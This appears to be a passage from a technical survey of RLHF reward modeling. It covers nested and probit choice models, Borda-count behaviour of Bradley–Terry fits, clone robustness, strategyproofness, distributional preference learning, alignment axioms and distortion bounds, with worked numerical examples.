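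The nested logit relaxes IIA only in part. The odds between two options in the same nest still don't depend on any other option, while the odds between options in different nests depend on every option in those two nests but on none outside them (*Alternative Graph Neural Networks*, 2025). The nested logit is also harder to fit. Finding the best utilities is straightforward once the dissimilarity parameters are fixed, but an algorithm that estimates both together can get stuck at a suboptimal solution (Pham, Mai and Hoang, *On the Estimation of Multinomial Logit and Nested Logit Models*, 2025).

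For reward modeling, the bigger obstacle is probably the nests themselves. A transport planner can list the modes of travel once, but a developer would need new nests for every prompt, perhaps by grouping responses with similar embeddings. Responses can also be alike in several ways at once, in content, length or tone. A variant called the cross-nested logit allows an option to belong partly to several nests, at the cost of an even harder fitting problem. (Mixed logit, another common remedy, lets tastes vary from person to person instead.)

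### Correlated probit

Thurstone's full equation already represented similarity through $\rho$, the correlation between two options' noise. The correlated probit extends this to larger sets by drawing all the utilities from one joint normal distribution, with a mean for each option and a covariance for each pair, so it needs no predefined nests. Suppose the car and the two buses have equal average utilities and equally variable noise, and the car's noise is independent of the buses'. If the two buses' noise terms are also independent of each other, the car is chosen a third of the time. The car's share rises to 38% when the correlation between the buses is 0.5, 45% when it is 0.9, and 50%, the intuitive answer, when it is 1.

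Every pair of options splits evenly at all of these correlations, so the correlation can't be estimated from pairwise data. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove more generally in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* that with three or more options, infinitely many combinations of means and covariances give the same pairwise probabilities. They also prove that choices of the best of three options are enough to identify the means and covariances, apart from the scale's arbitrary zero and unit and any noise that all the options share.

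The data requirement is less encouraging, because the number of three-way rankings their theorem requires grows with the square of the number of options. They show that no method can do much better, since every pair of options has to appear together many times. The theorem's other factors are too large for it to give a practical estimate of sample size. Because each response appears in so few comparisons, a developer would have to predict the covariances from the text, as reward models already do with the scores.

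Cherapanamjeri and colleagues present their work as a contribution to RLHF, but they tested it on people's preferences for sushi, jokes and films. Each model predicted which of two items a person would prefer, given that person's ranking of four others. On the sushi data in which everyone had ranked every item, the probit trained on choices from three was right 68% of the time, against 66% for Luce's model, whose predictions don't depend on the ranking of the other four. On jokes and most of the film data, the two were equally accurate. The correlations mattered more for choosing a menu. The best two kinds of sushi to offer were two cuts of tuna according to Luce's model, but tuna and sea urchin, which divides people sharply, according to the probit. More people found their favorite on the probit's menu.

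No one appears to have trained a chatbot reward model with either remedy. Tang and Feng name both as possible extensions but implement neither. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) uses nested logit in bandit algorithms, which learn by trial and error which action gives the highest reward. The closest application to chatbots is *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), which adds Thurstone's covariances to a model of votes from Chatbot Arena. It ranks whole chatbots, each with thousands of votes. Because the votes compare only two chatbots at a time, many different sets of covariances fit them equally well.

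## What the fitted reward means when raters disagree

Suppose a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' choices between answers, and 80% of those customers are too well off to qualify for a Pell Grant (US federal aid for low-income students). Most of them would rather read about something else, so the reward model learns to give lower scores to answers that mention the grant. For the other 20%, that information could determine whether they can afford college.

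Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use this example to introduce *hidden context*, which is anything that affects a judgment but is not an input to the reward model. Here it is the customer's income. It can also be the identity of the rater, the instructions the rater followed, or the day of the week. If $u(a,z)$ is the utility of response $a$ in context $z$, the data show only

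$$p(a,b)=\text{the share of contexts in which } u(a,z)>u(b,z)$$

with ties counting as half. Thurstone's model is the special case in which $z$ consists of independent normal noise on each response. Some hidden context is therefore present in almost any dataset, and a single score has to summarize it somehow.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Maximum likelihood summarizes it by ranking responses according to their Borda count, the average rate at which each one wins against the others. To see why, suppose that raters compare every pair among $m$ responses equally often, that data are unlimited, and that each response has its own free score $r_a$. If $r_a$ rises slightly, each pair that includes $a$ changes the Bradley–Terry loss at a rate of $\sigma(r_a-r_c)-p(a,c)$, the predicted win rate minus the observed one. At the minimum these changes cancel out:

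$$\sum_{c\ne a}\sigma(r_a-r_c)=\sum_{c\ne a}p(a,c)$$

The fitted model can be wrong about every single pair, but it gets each response's average win rate exactly right.

We still need to show that a higher score means a higher average. Adding ½ to both sides treats $a$ as having also played a copy of itself, so every response faces the same $m$ opponents. If $r_a>r_b$, then $\sigma(r_a-r_c)>\sigma(r_b-r_c)$ for every opponent $c$, because $\sigma$ is strictly increasing, so $a$ has the higher predicted average. Since the predicted averages equal the observed ones, the scores and the Borda counts put the responses in the same order.

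In a complete round-robin tournament, for example, Zermelo's ratings rank the chess players by their number of wins.

The first step depends on the logistic link. With Thurstone's normal link, the loss gives more weight to errors on pairs with large gaps, so the plain averages no longer have to match. The second step needs a link without flat stretches. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) describes a model that estimates the link from the data. Because this link can have flat stretches, the paper recommends ranking by Borda count instead of by the fitted scores.

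Siththaranjan and colleagues also describe the Borda count more intuitively, as a response's percentile among all responses within each context, averaged over contexts. Percentiles don't measure how much better one response is than the next, so the well-off customers' mild boredom counts as much per person as the poorer customers' need, and the fitted reward disfavors the grant.

One of their artificial datasets shows how far the Borda count can depart from average utility. The options are numbers $a$ between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an option is worth $a$ to everyone. From 0.8 upwards, it is worth $2a$ in half the contexts and nothing in the other half, so its average utility is still $a$. Option 0.9 is at the 90th percentile in half the contexts and the 10th in the other half, which gives it a Borda count of 0.5. Option 0.4 has the same Borda count, although its average utility is less than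 half as high.

If hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution for every response, as ordinary carelessness does, the Borda count ranks responses by average utility, except under some unusual noise distributions. This problem arises when context affects some kinds of response more than others, as income does here.

In general, no way of fitting the scores would recover average utility. Suppose response A is worth 0 to everybody, while B is worth 3 to half of the raters and $-1$ to the rest, for an average of 1. If B were worth 1 to half and $-3$ to the rest, its average would be $-1$. Raters who always choose what they prefer would split evenly in both cases. Noise in the raters' choices reveals something about the strength of their preferences, but Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that even with two raters who both follow Bradley–Terry,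 any algorithm can miss their average reward by an arbitrarily large amount. For example, a 75% preference could mean that both raters have a utility gap of 1.1, or that one has a gap of 10 and the other is indifferent.

### What happens when the conditions fail

The proof assumed that the loss has a finite minimum, that raters compare all pairs equally often, and that every response has its own score. The first assumption is easy to drop. The usual remedy is a penalty on large scores, which adds a term proportional to $r_a$ to the left side of the equation. This term also rises with the score, so the order stays the same.

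The choice of pairs matters more. In most preference datasets, a language model writes both responses, so common kinds of response are compared with each other often and rare ones seldom. If the two responses are independent draws from the same distribution, the scores rank responses by a Borda count that weights each opponent by its frequency. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove this for DPO in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, where the ranking applies to the factor by which training multiplies each response's probability.

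Who wins can then depend on which opponents the language model happened to write. In Shirali and colleagues' example, two equally common types of rater follow Bradley–Terry with these rewards:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

If response 3 makes up 2% of the data and the other two share the rest equally, response 2 ranks first. Raising response 3's share to 4% puts response 1 first instead. More data would not change this, since the calculation already assumes an unlimited amount. Such a small change can reverse the order here because the raters split almost exactly evenly between responses 1 and 2.

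The noise level can also change the ranking. When all three responses are equally common, response 1 ranks first, but doubling every rater's noise puts response 2 ahead. If all raters shared a single utility, the extra noise would only shrink the gaps between the fitted rewards.

Shirali and colleagues used 5,101 people's answers to a Pew Research Center question about how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else, and calculated Borda counts for the four answers, which ranged from "very likely" to "not at all likely". With the answers sampled equally often, the third answer on the scale had the highest Borda count, although it was no group's favorite. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability between the answers changed the winner.

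If the pairs follow no such pattern, each response's total wins still match the model's prediction, but average win rates are no longer comparable because the responses have faced different opponents. Bradley–Terry corrects for this, as Zermelo wanted, but the correction is reliable only if one utility per response explains the results.

The assumption about free scores never holds for a neural reward model. If the score is a weighted sum of features, the equation for the minimum applies to features instead of responses. For example, if length is a feature and winning responses are an average of 20 words longer than losing ones, the fitted model predicts exactly that average difference. The Borda theorem is best read as describing what a very flexible reward model would converge to given plenty of data on each kind of response.

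### Five raters and three colors

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* gives a small example of Borda ranking. Five people rank three colors. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. A color earns a point each time someone ranks it above another color.

| | From the two | From the three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Blue | 0 | 6 | 6 |
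| Green | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Fitting Bradley–Terry to these preferences gives red, blue and green weights of 4.69, 3.46 and 1, so red wins even though three of the five people like blue best.

| | Raters | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |
| Red's average win rate | 70% | 70% |
| Blue's average win rate | 60% | 60% |
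| Green's average win rate | 20% | 20% |

The model matches all three averages but mispredicts all three pairs. Red's unanimous wins over green raise its score, and since each color has only one score, they also raise its predicted chance of beating blue. With a uniform reference policy and a KL penalty of $\beta=0.1$, a policy trained with RLHF would answer "red" about 95% of the time.

Without green, and with each rater's preference between red and blue unchanged, blue wins the only remaining comparison by 60% to 40%. The same training would then produce "blue" about 98% of the time.

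This violates the economist Kenneth Arrow's version of independence of irrelevant alternatives. His condition applies to rules that combine individual rankings into a group ranking, and it requires that the group's order of two options depend only on how each member ranks those two. The group's order of red and blue can change even without removing green. If the three blue supporters moved green from third place to second, red would fall to 4 points and blue would win with 6.

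Luce's condition, unlike Arrow's, concerns the odds with which people choose from different menus. When the five people pick their favorite from red and blue, the split is 2 to 3, and it is still 2 to 3 when they pick from all three colors. Adding green therefore leaves the odds between red and blue unchanged, as Luce's condition requires, but reverses the order of their fitted rewards. Luce's condition does fail for blue and green, which split 3 to 2 as a pair and 3 to 0 when red is available. The fitted model itself always satisfies Luce's condition. Arrow's condition fails because of how the fitting procedure combines the raters' choices.

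*Jackpot!* also reports a test of this on real language models. The researchers generated 2,048 comparisons by repeatedly drawing two colors and a random member of the population. They trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 2B, then a policy prompted to name its favorite color. The policy gave nearly all its probability to red when there were three colors, but to blue when there were only red and blue. A second policy, trained to approximate a maximal lottery (the mixture of responses that no rival beats), chose blue in both cases.

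In a third test, the population's preferences formed a cycle. RLHF always produced a single color, which happened to be green, while the other method produced each color about a third of the time. But this test used no KL penalty, and as in the earlier cycles, even a modest one would have kept all three colors in use. The reversal between red and blue would still have occurred with a modest penalty, as the 95% figure above shows.

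Other voting rules have drawbacks too. Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule can always produce a consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences and satisfy his independence condition unless it follows one person. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies the theorem to RLHF and concludes that developers should disclose which voting rule they use. Few developers would recognize that they had chosen one, but An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe training losses as implicit voting rules, and a developer who picks the Bradley–Terry loss for convenience gets something close to Borda. The same data can be used with other rules. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pairwise win rates are enough to calculate several rules based on majorities. Win rates are also enough to calculate maximal lotteries, which avoid Arrow's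 result by choosing at random.

### Why duplicates shift the reward

Once raters disagree, adding copies of a response can reorder the others, because it changes their average win rates.

Let green make up a share $g$ of the responses in the color example, with raters splitting evenly between copies of the same color. Red's average win rate minus blue's is then

$$0.4\,g-0.1\,(1-g)$$

Red gets the highest reward only if green makes up more than 20% of the responses. With one response of each color, green's share is 33%, and red ranks first. With one green response and five others, green's share is 17%, and blue ranks first. The copies add no information about anyone's preferences, but they change which color ranks first.

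Procaccia and colleagues study this problem for approximate clones, which are responses so similar that every rater values them almost equally, such as two answers that differ by one synonym. They call a method robust if the change in fitted rewards from adding a clone shrinks to zero as the clone gets closer to the original. They prove that standard maximum likelihood with a penalty on large scores is not robust.

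Procaccia and colleagues' remedy is to give less weight to responses that have close neighbors. They represent every possible response as a point in a space, and a response's weight is the share of that space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. They then multiply the loss for each comparison by the weights of both responses. For example, in a square with responses at three corners, the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a clone very close to the third response lowers the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24, and the third response and its clone share the remaining 0.42. They prove that this method is robust if raters' utilities change smoothly across the space and the data contain enough comparisons of every pair.

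In one test, GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of Paris and also played three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A standard reward model gave descriptions of romance the highest average reward, but adding clones to the dataset made it give descriptions of art the highest. The weighted version's rewards hardly changed.

Procaccia and colleagues caution that the experiment doesn't show how common such clones are, since ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" may not divide neatly into topics. The weights also depend on how the developer represents similarity and defines the space of possible responses, though other spaces gave similar results in their test. The scores still follow a Borda count, but a weighted one. If red, green and blue are equally far apart, each has a weight of a third, and red still beats the majority's favorite.

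Clones can give a company an advantage even when raters agree. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies public leaderboards that rank chatbots by users' votes. It assumes that Bradley–Terry is exactly true, but each pair of chatbots receives only tens to hundreds of votes, so luck affects the ranking. A company that enters the same chatbot twice gets two chances at a lucky score. The paper proposes that each company also rank its own entries. Where the votes contradict that ranking, all the entries involved receive the lowest of their scores, which cancels the benefit of a lucky copy. The advantage from luck disappears as votes accumulate, unlike the advantage in the color example.

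### The incentive to misreport

Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count can reward dishonesty. The three blue supporters in the color example prefer red to green, but if they claim the opposite, red drops to 4 points and blue wins with 6. Two of them could also make blue win by lying, and one could force a tie. They only have to choose green whenever it is compared with red, so checking their answers about blue would not reveal the lie.

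Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask whether another method could remove this incentive. They call a method strategyproof if no rater can get a policy they like better by misreporting. Two existing methods designed for raters with diverse preferences fail this test. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, one of these methods lets a single dishonest rater make the policy almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature nobody cares about.

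Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ raters, any fully strategyproof method can end up with as little as $1/k$ of the best achievable average utility. For a team of 40, about the size of InstructGPT's, that is 2.5%. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular rater, whom all the others may disagree with, or always choose between the same two responses, which may both be worthless.

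They therefore settle for a method that leaves raters only a small incentive to lie. It fits a separate reward function to each rater and takes the median of the raters' weights on each feature. Suppose three raters' weights on length are $-1$, 0.2 and 0.5. If the third rater pretends to have a weight of 5, the mean rises from $-0.1$ to 1.4, but the median stays at 0.2. The method also evaluates policies pessimistically to allow for errors in the estimated weights. Under further assumptions about the available policies and the coverage of the data, the remaining incentive shrinks as each rater supplies more comparisons, and the policy approaches the best one as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow.

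This needs a record of who made each judgment and enough judgments from each person to fit a reward function. The practical risk also depends on who the raters are. A contractor who labels a few hundred pairs out of 100,000 has little influence on the fitted reward and no control over which pairs appear. An organized group of users who rate a public chatbot's answers could have much more influence on the reward and more control over the pairs.

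### Estimating a spread of scores

A developer who can't record the hidden context may still be able to detect it. In distributional preference learning (DPL), Siththaranjan and colleagues train the reward model to return a distribution of scores for each response. One version returns a mean and a variance, like the Gaussian reward model described earlier. The other, called categorical, assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores between 0 and 1. Both versions treat a preference for one response as its random score exceeding the other's.

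The spread is supposed to represent disagreement between contexts, not a shortage of data, so it should remain even with unlimited comparisons. To summarize it for a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate

$$r^2=\frac{\text{variance of the mean scores}}{\text{variance of the mean scores}+\text{average variance within a response}}$$

A value of 1 means the responses themselves account for all the variation in utility, and lower values mean hidden context accounts for more of it.

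Siththaranjan and colleagues tested distributional preference learning (DPL) on a public dataset from Anthropic. Raters judged about half of the pairs by which response was more helpful and honest, and the other half by which was less harmful. A reward model trained on both halves doesn't receive the instruction as input, but in the original data the instruction could often be inferred from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke bad behavior. They therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the dataset under the opposite instruction. When GPT-3.5 used the same instruction as the human rater, the two agreed 63% of the time.

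They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B as a reward model and gave it 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. Each pair had one safe and one harmful response. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the harmful response higher. The table also shows how often each reward model agreed with human raters about which of two responses to other prompts was more helpful.

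| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL, mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL, categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

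Pooling the two kinds of label produced a reward model that scored the harmful response higher in a quarter of the cases. A harmful answer is usually more helpful than a refusal, which raises its pooled score.

Ranking responses by DPL's average scores worked slightly worse than using the standard model. The improvement came from the cautious versions, which rank responses by the 1st percentile of their scores. A jailbroken response does well under one instruction and badly under the other, so its distribution is wide and its 1st percentile is low. The cautious categorical version chose the harmful response in 25 of the 187 pairs, compared with 47 for the standard model, and lost 2 percentage points of helpfulness accuracy. The cautious mean-and-variance version chose it in 38 pairs, a much less convincing difference.

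DPL also detected the mixture of labels without any information about the instructions.

| Training labels | $r^2$, mean and variance | $r^2$, categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions gave the lowest value for the pooled data, but their values for the same data differ so much that a single value means little on its own. A developer with one dataset and an $r^2$ of 0.6 could not conclude that 40% of the variation in utility comes from hidden context. The relabeling made the two instructions conflict more often than in the original dataset, so the drop would probably be smaller in the original.

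Ranking responses by a low percentile is cautious, but it has a drawback outside jailbreaks because it penalizes any response that people disagree about. For example, information about Pell Grants is very valuable to some customers and mildly annoying to the rest, so a reward model that ranks this way could score it even lower than an ordinary one would.

A wide spread doesn't show why raters disagreed. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) distinguishes lasting differences between people from indifference that a forced choice hides. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some raters have only a weak preference, or form one on the spot because they were asked. Letting raters answer "no preference" would separate some of these cases.

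## What pooling raters costs in agreement and average welfare

When raters disagree, a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to their pooled comparisons ranks responses roughly by Borda count. This ranking can fail to respect points on which raters agree, the standard voting theorists use, and can do badly on average welfare, the standard economists are more likely to use.

Two conditions define what it means for a reward to respect raters' agreement. *Pareto optimality* requires that if every rater prefers A to B, A gets a higher reward than B. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires that if the majority verdicts on all the pairs fit into one ranking, the reward reproduces that ranking.

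Bradley–Terry satisfies Pareto optimality if each response has its own free score, raters have consistent rankings and they compare all pairs equally often. If everyone prefers A to B, anyone who ranks B above some third response also ranks A above it. A therefore beats B directly and does at least as well as B against every other response, so its Borda count is higher. Even under these conditions, Bradley–Terry can violate majority consistency. In the color example, majority verdicts rank blue first, but the fitted reward puts red first.

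### A unanimous preference that the reward reverses

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that both conditions can fail if the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of a response's features. In a reward model, the features are the network's embedding of the response, which Ge and colleagues treat as fixed.

The counterexample has two features and six responses, which form three pairs of near-copies. Suppose the features are length and accuracy, both measured relative to response C. Two of the three raters care mainly about accuracy and slightly prefer longer answers (weights of 2 on accuracy and 0.5 on length). The third cares only about length and prefers short answers (a weight of $-1$ on length). Each rater judges every pair and always chooses the response with the higher utility.

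| Response | Length | Accuracy | Utility to the two | Utility to the third | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.93 |
| A′ | 1.9 | 1 | 2.95 | −1.9 | 0.89 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | −1 | 0.51 |
| B′ | 0.9 | 1 | 2.45 | −0.9 | 0.47 |
| C′ | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.04 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

C′ is shorter and more accurate than C, so all three raters prefer it, but the fitted reward ranks C higher. The table follows the majority's ranking, so this one error violates both conditions.

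The fitted weights are 0.42 on length and only 0.09 on accuracy. Two-thirds of the raters prefer A to B, and two-thirds prefer B to C, so the loss is low when the reward gap between A and B is similar to the gap between B and C. The difference in length is the same for both pairs, but B is also more accurate than C, so the gaps are similar only if accuracy has almost no weight. Ranking C′ above C would require more than twice as much weight on accuracy as on length, which would make the gap between B and C more than three times the gap between A and B. Since C and C′ are nearly identical, each comparison that the reward gets wrong adds only about 0.02 to the loss, relative to a tie.

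If the scores could vary independently, training could raise the score of C′ without changing the others. A linear reward doesn't allow this, because the same two weights determine all six scores. The weights of the two majority raters would satisfy both conditions, but minimizing the loss gives different weights. Ge and colleagues show that the same can happen with the hinge loss and other convex losses.

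No fixed amount of flexibility in the reward is always enough to remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that both conditions can fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree. Pareto optimality can also fail for networks with bounded weights and one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two units. However, the polynomial counterexample needs more responses as the degree rises, from 8 for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10, and the proofs don't show that a large network will fail on an ordinary dataset.

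Hollender and Kraiczy also show that limiting the size of the weights can cause a Pareto violation even with a single, perfectly consistent rater. Training uses the limited weight to fit the pairs that differ most and may rank a close pair incorrectly. Disagreement has a similar effect because a large score gap on a disputed pair increases the loss whichever response scores higher. If the feature differences between compared responses all have the same length and point equally often in every direction, linear rewards satisfy Pareto optimality under some further assumptions, but majority consistency can still fail.

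With many raters, somebody nearly always dissents, so strict unanimity is rare. It is more common when the "raters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, which is the case Hollender and Kraiczy have in mind. A violation would then mean giving one response a higher reward than another even though it is both less helpful and more toxic.

### Rules that respect agreement

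One possible remedy is to replace the votes on each pair with the majority's verdict before fitting the reward. Ge and colleagues show that this guarantees majority consistency, but also prove that no linear rule based only on majority verdicts can guarantee Pareto optimality.

Their own rule, called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, also uses unanimous preferences. A response's Copeland score is the number of other responses it beats by a majority. The rule gives first place to the highest-scoring response that some set of weights can rank at the top without contradicting a unanimous preference, then fills each later place in the same way. In the example, the Copeland scores run from 5 for A down to 0 for C, and the rule returns the majority's ranking.

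The rule satisfies both conditions, but it assumes that each rater's own ranking fits some linear reward. It also determines only an order, whereas RLHF with a KL penalty depends on how far apart the rewards are. Ge and colleagues present the rule as theory and did not aim to outperform existing methods.

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) drop the assumption about raters in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*. They add an adjustable number, called slack, to the linear reward of each response and look for the smallest total slack that satisfies both conditions. If majority preferences form cycles, they discard enough majority verdicts to break the cycles but keep all the unanimous ones. (They also note that the proof by Ge and colleagues gives a wrong value for the weights of the majority, which is easy to correct. The weights in the table above work.)

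A new response has no slack, so in practice only the linear part is useful. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore developed a version that also penalizes the linear part for each pair it gets wrong. They tested it on groups of five people who each ranked four statements written by a language model. The table shows results for 500 groups, with 768 features per statement.

| Linear reward | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
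|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| With a penalty for wrong pairs | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The second column overstates the practical difference. Many of those majorities may have been three to two, and Bradley–Terry is fitted to the vote shares rather than the winners. The new method directly minimizes errors on the observed rankings, so its low error rates don't show how well it would rank new statements. The reversed unanimous preferences are uncommon but harder to excuse, since nobody in those groups wanted the order that the reward gave.

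### Why does RLHF work anyway?

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that developers usually pay only one person to judge each pair. They assume that each pair of responses to a prompt is judged by exactly one labeler and that the reward model can give each response any score. Each observed win rate is then either 0 or 1, so a response's Borda count depends only on how many pairs it won. Under these assumptions, RLHF always ranks a Condorcet winner first, because a response that won all its pairs gets the highest reward. It also satisfies pairwise majority consistency, because if the labels fit a single ranking, the reward reproduces it.

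One judgment per pair is realistic for many datasets. The assumption that labelers judge every pair also holds when a labeler ranks all the responses to a prompt, as InstructGPT's labelers did, or when a prompt has only two responses.

The theorem's weak point is that when only one person judges a pair, that person's verdict counts as the majority verdict. Suppose a developer asks one randomly chosen member of the population in the color example about each pair of colors. Everyone prefers red to green, but only 40% prefer red to blue, and 40% prefer green to blue. The labels put red first 40% of the time and form a cycle 24% of the time. They put blue first only 36% of the time, even though most people like blue best. The theorem holds in all of these cases.

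Reward models also share parameters across prompts. If a dataset has thousands of similar prompts, each labeled once by a different person, a network that doesn't memorize the labels will learn roughly the share of people who prefer each kind of response. The reward then moves back towards a Borda ranking of the whole population, which the assumption was supposed to avoid.

Xiao and colleagues call RLHF's success in meeting these conditions "largely incidental", a by-product of labeling costs. For developers who can afford several judgments per pair, they propose training on the majority's preference. With free scores and complete rankings, this orders responses by Copeland score and satisfies both conditions. But the same loss fails Pareto optimality when rewards are linear, and it treats a 51% majority the same as a unanimous one.

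A simpler explanation for RLHF's success is that raters often agree, as InstructGPT's labelers did. When most people rank the responses in the same order, most reasonable voting rules choose the same response. Developers also tend to measure success by win rate, or how often people prefer the new policy's responses, which can be high even when a minority is much worse off.

### A small gain for most and a large loss for a few

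Shirali and colleagues give an example of such a loss. Ninety percent of users value response 1 at 0.5 and response 2 at 1. The other 10% also value response 1 at 0.5, but they find response 2 offensive and value it at $-10$. Switching from response 1 to response 2 gains each member of the majority 0.5 and costs each member of the minority 10.5. Average utility therefore changes by

$$0.9\times0.5-0.1\times10.5=-0.6$$

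If each user follows Bradley–Terry, members of the majority choose response 2, the offensive one, about 62% of the time, and members of the minority almost never do. Overall, response 2 wins 56% of comparisons, and its fitted reward is 0.24 higher than that of response 1. With a KL penalty of 0.1 and a reference policy that produces both responses equally often, RLHF would produce response 2 92% of the time.

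The comparisons contain very little information about the size of the minority's loss. If each minority rater's loss from response 2 were 2 instead of 10.5, response 2 would be the better response on average, but its win rate would rise only from 56% to 57%.

The calculation assumes that different people's utilities can be added together, but Bradley–Terry measures each person's utility in units of that person's noise. A loss of 10.5 therefore means that the person would practically never choose the response by mistake, which isn't quite the same as suffering 21 times as much as another person gains.

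Shirali and colleagues give a technical argument for using the average. Comparisons don't determine the zero of any group's utility scale. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' utilities ranks responses in the same order whatever the zeros are. Maximizing the utility of the worst-off group fails this test because the zeros determine which group counts as worst off.

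### Distortion

How much average utility can a method lose in this way? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) answer this in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They give each user a utility $u$ between 0 and 1 for every response, and the user chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(u(x)-u(y))\big)$$

Here $\beta$ measures how reliably users choose the response they like better, and is unrelated to the KL penalty. At $\beta=5$, a user choosing between responses worth 1 and 0 picks the worse one 0.7% of the time.

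A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy that the method produces from unlimited comparisons, taken at its highest value across all possible populations. A distortion of 1 would mean that the method always finds the best policy, and a distortion of 2 means that for some populations it achieves only about half of the best possible average utility.

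Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

The bound is $2.5\times1.0067/0.9933$, or about 2.53, at $\beta=5$. It is 1.08 at $\beta=1$ and approaches $\beta/2$ when $\beta$ is large. The bound gets worse as users become more reliable, because they make fewer of the mistakes that reveal how strong their preferences are.

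The loss occurs because the logistic link is curved. If it were linear, the rate at which A beats B would equal one half plus a constant times the average difference in utility, and enough comparisons would identify the response with the highest average utility. But the logistic curve is steep near zero and flattens further away. At $\beta=5$, a utility gap of 0.1 moves the probability 12 percentage points from 50%, while a gap of 1 moves it only 49 points. Small gaps therefore get more weight relative to their size than large ones.

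Suppose 20% of users value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the other 80% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. These preferences almost exactly cancel out, so A beats each of the other responses about 50% of the time. The other responses also split evenly among themselves. The data therefore look the same whichever response is A, and A can only be picked by guessing. With many responses, the guess will nearly always be wrong and give an average utility of 0.08 instead of 0.2, a ratio of 2.5. Making the minority smaller and the majority's preference weaker brings the ratio up to the bound of 2.53.

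If each user supplies several comparisons, a method could in principle find A by looking for users whose answers follow the same pattern. The bound still applies to any method that rarely chooses a response that loses to all the others. RLHF and Nash learning are such methods when there is no KL constraint.

### What a KL constraint changes

The table gives each method's distortion, with values at $\beta=5$ where the theory provides them. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF because both produce the same policy in this setting.

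| Method | No KL constraint | KL constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least 2.53 | At least 2.53 |
| Nash learning | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| RLHF and DPO | More than 2.53, at most 6.42 | Can grow exponentially with $\beta$ |

Without a constraint, RLHF's distortion is at least about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large, which is twice the distortion of Nash learning. With a constraint, RLHF's distortion can be unbounded if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently.

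The constraint can hurt RLHF when the responses in the dataset differ from those the reference policy generates. Let $\beta=5$, and suppose that 95% of users value response C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0, while the other 5% value B at 1 and A and C at 0. B beats C 5.6% of the time because of the minority, while A beats C only 4.2% of the time. If C is 50 times as common in the data as A or B, most comparisons involving A or B are against C, so B gets a higher reward than A.

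This does no harm if the policy can produce C, which has the highest reward and the highest average utility. But suppose the reference policy almost never produces C, and the constraint allows the policy to move freely only between A and B. RLHF then favors B, whose average utility is 0.05, over A, whose average utility is 0.19.

Nash learning avoids this because its policy wins at least half the time against every policy that the constraint allows, including the one with the highest average utility. This is enough to prove the bound for any reference policy and any choice of pairs. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that with a KL penalty instead of a fixed limit, the guarantee compares Nash learning's policy with the best policy that moves no further from the reference than it does.

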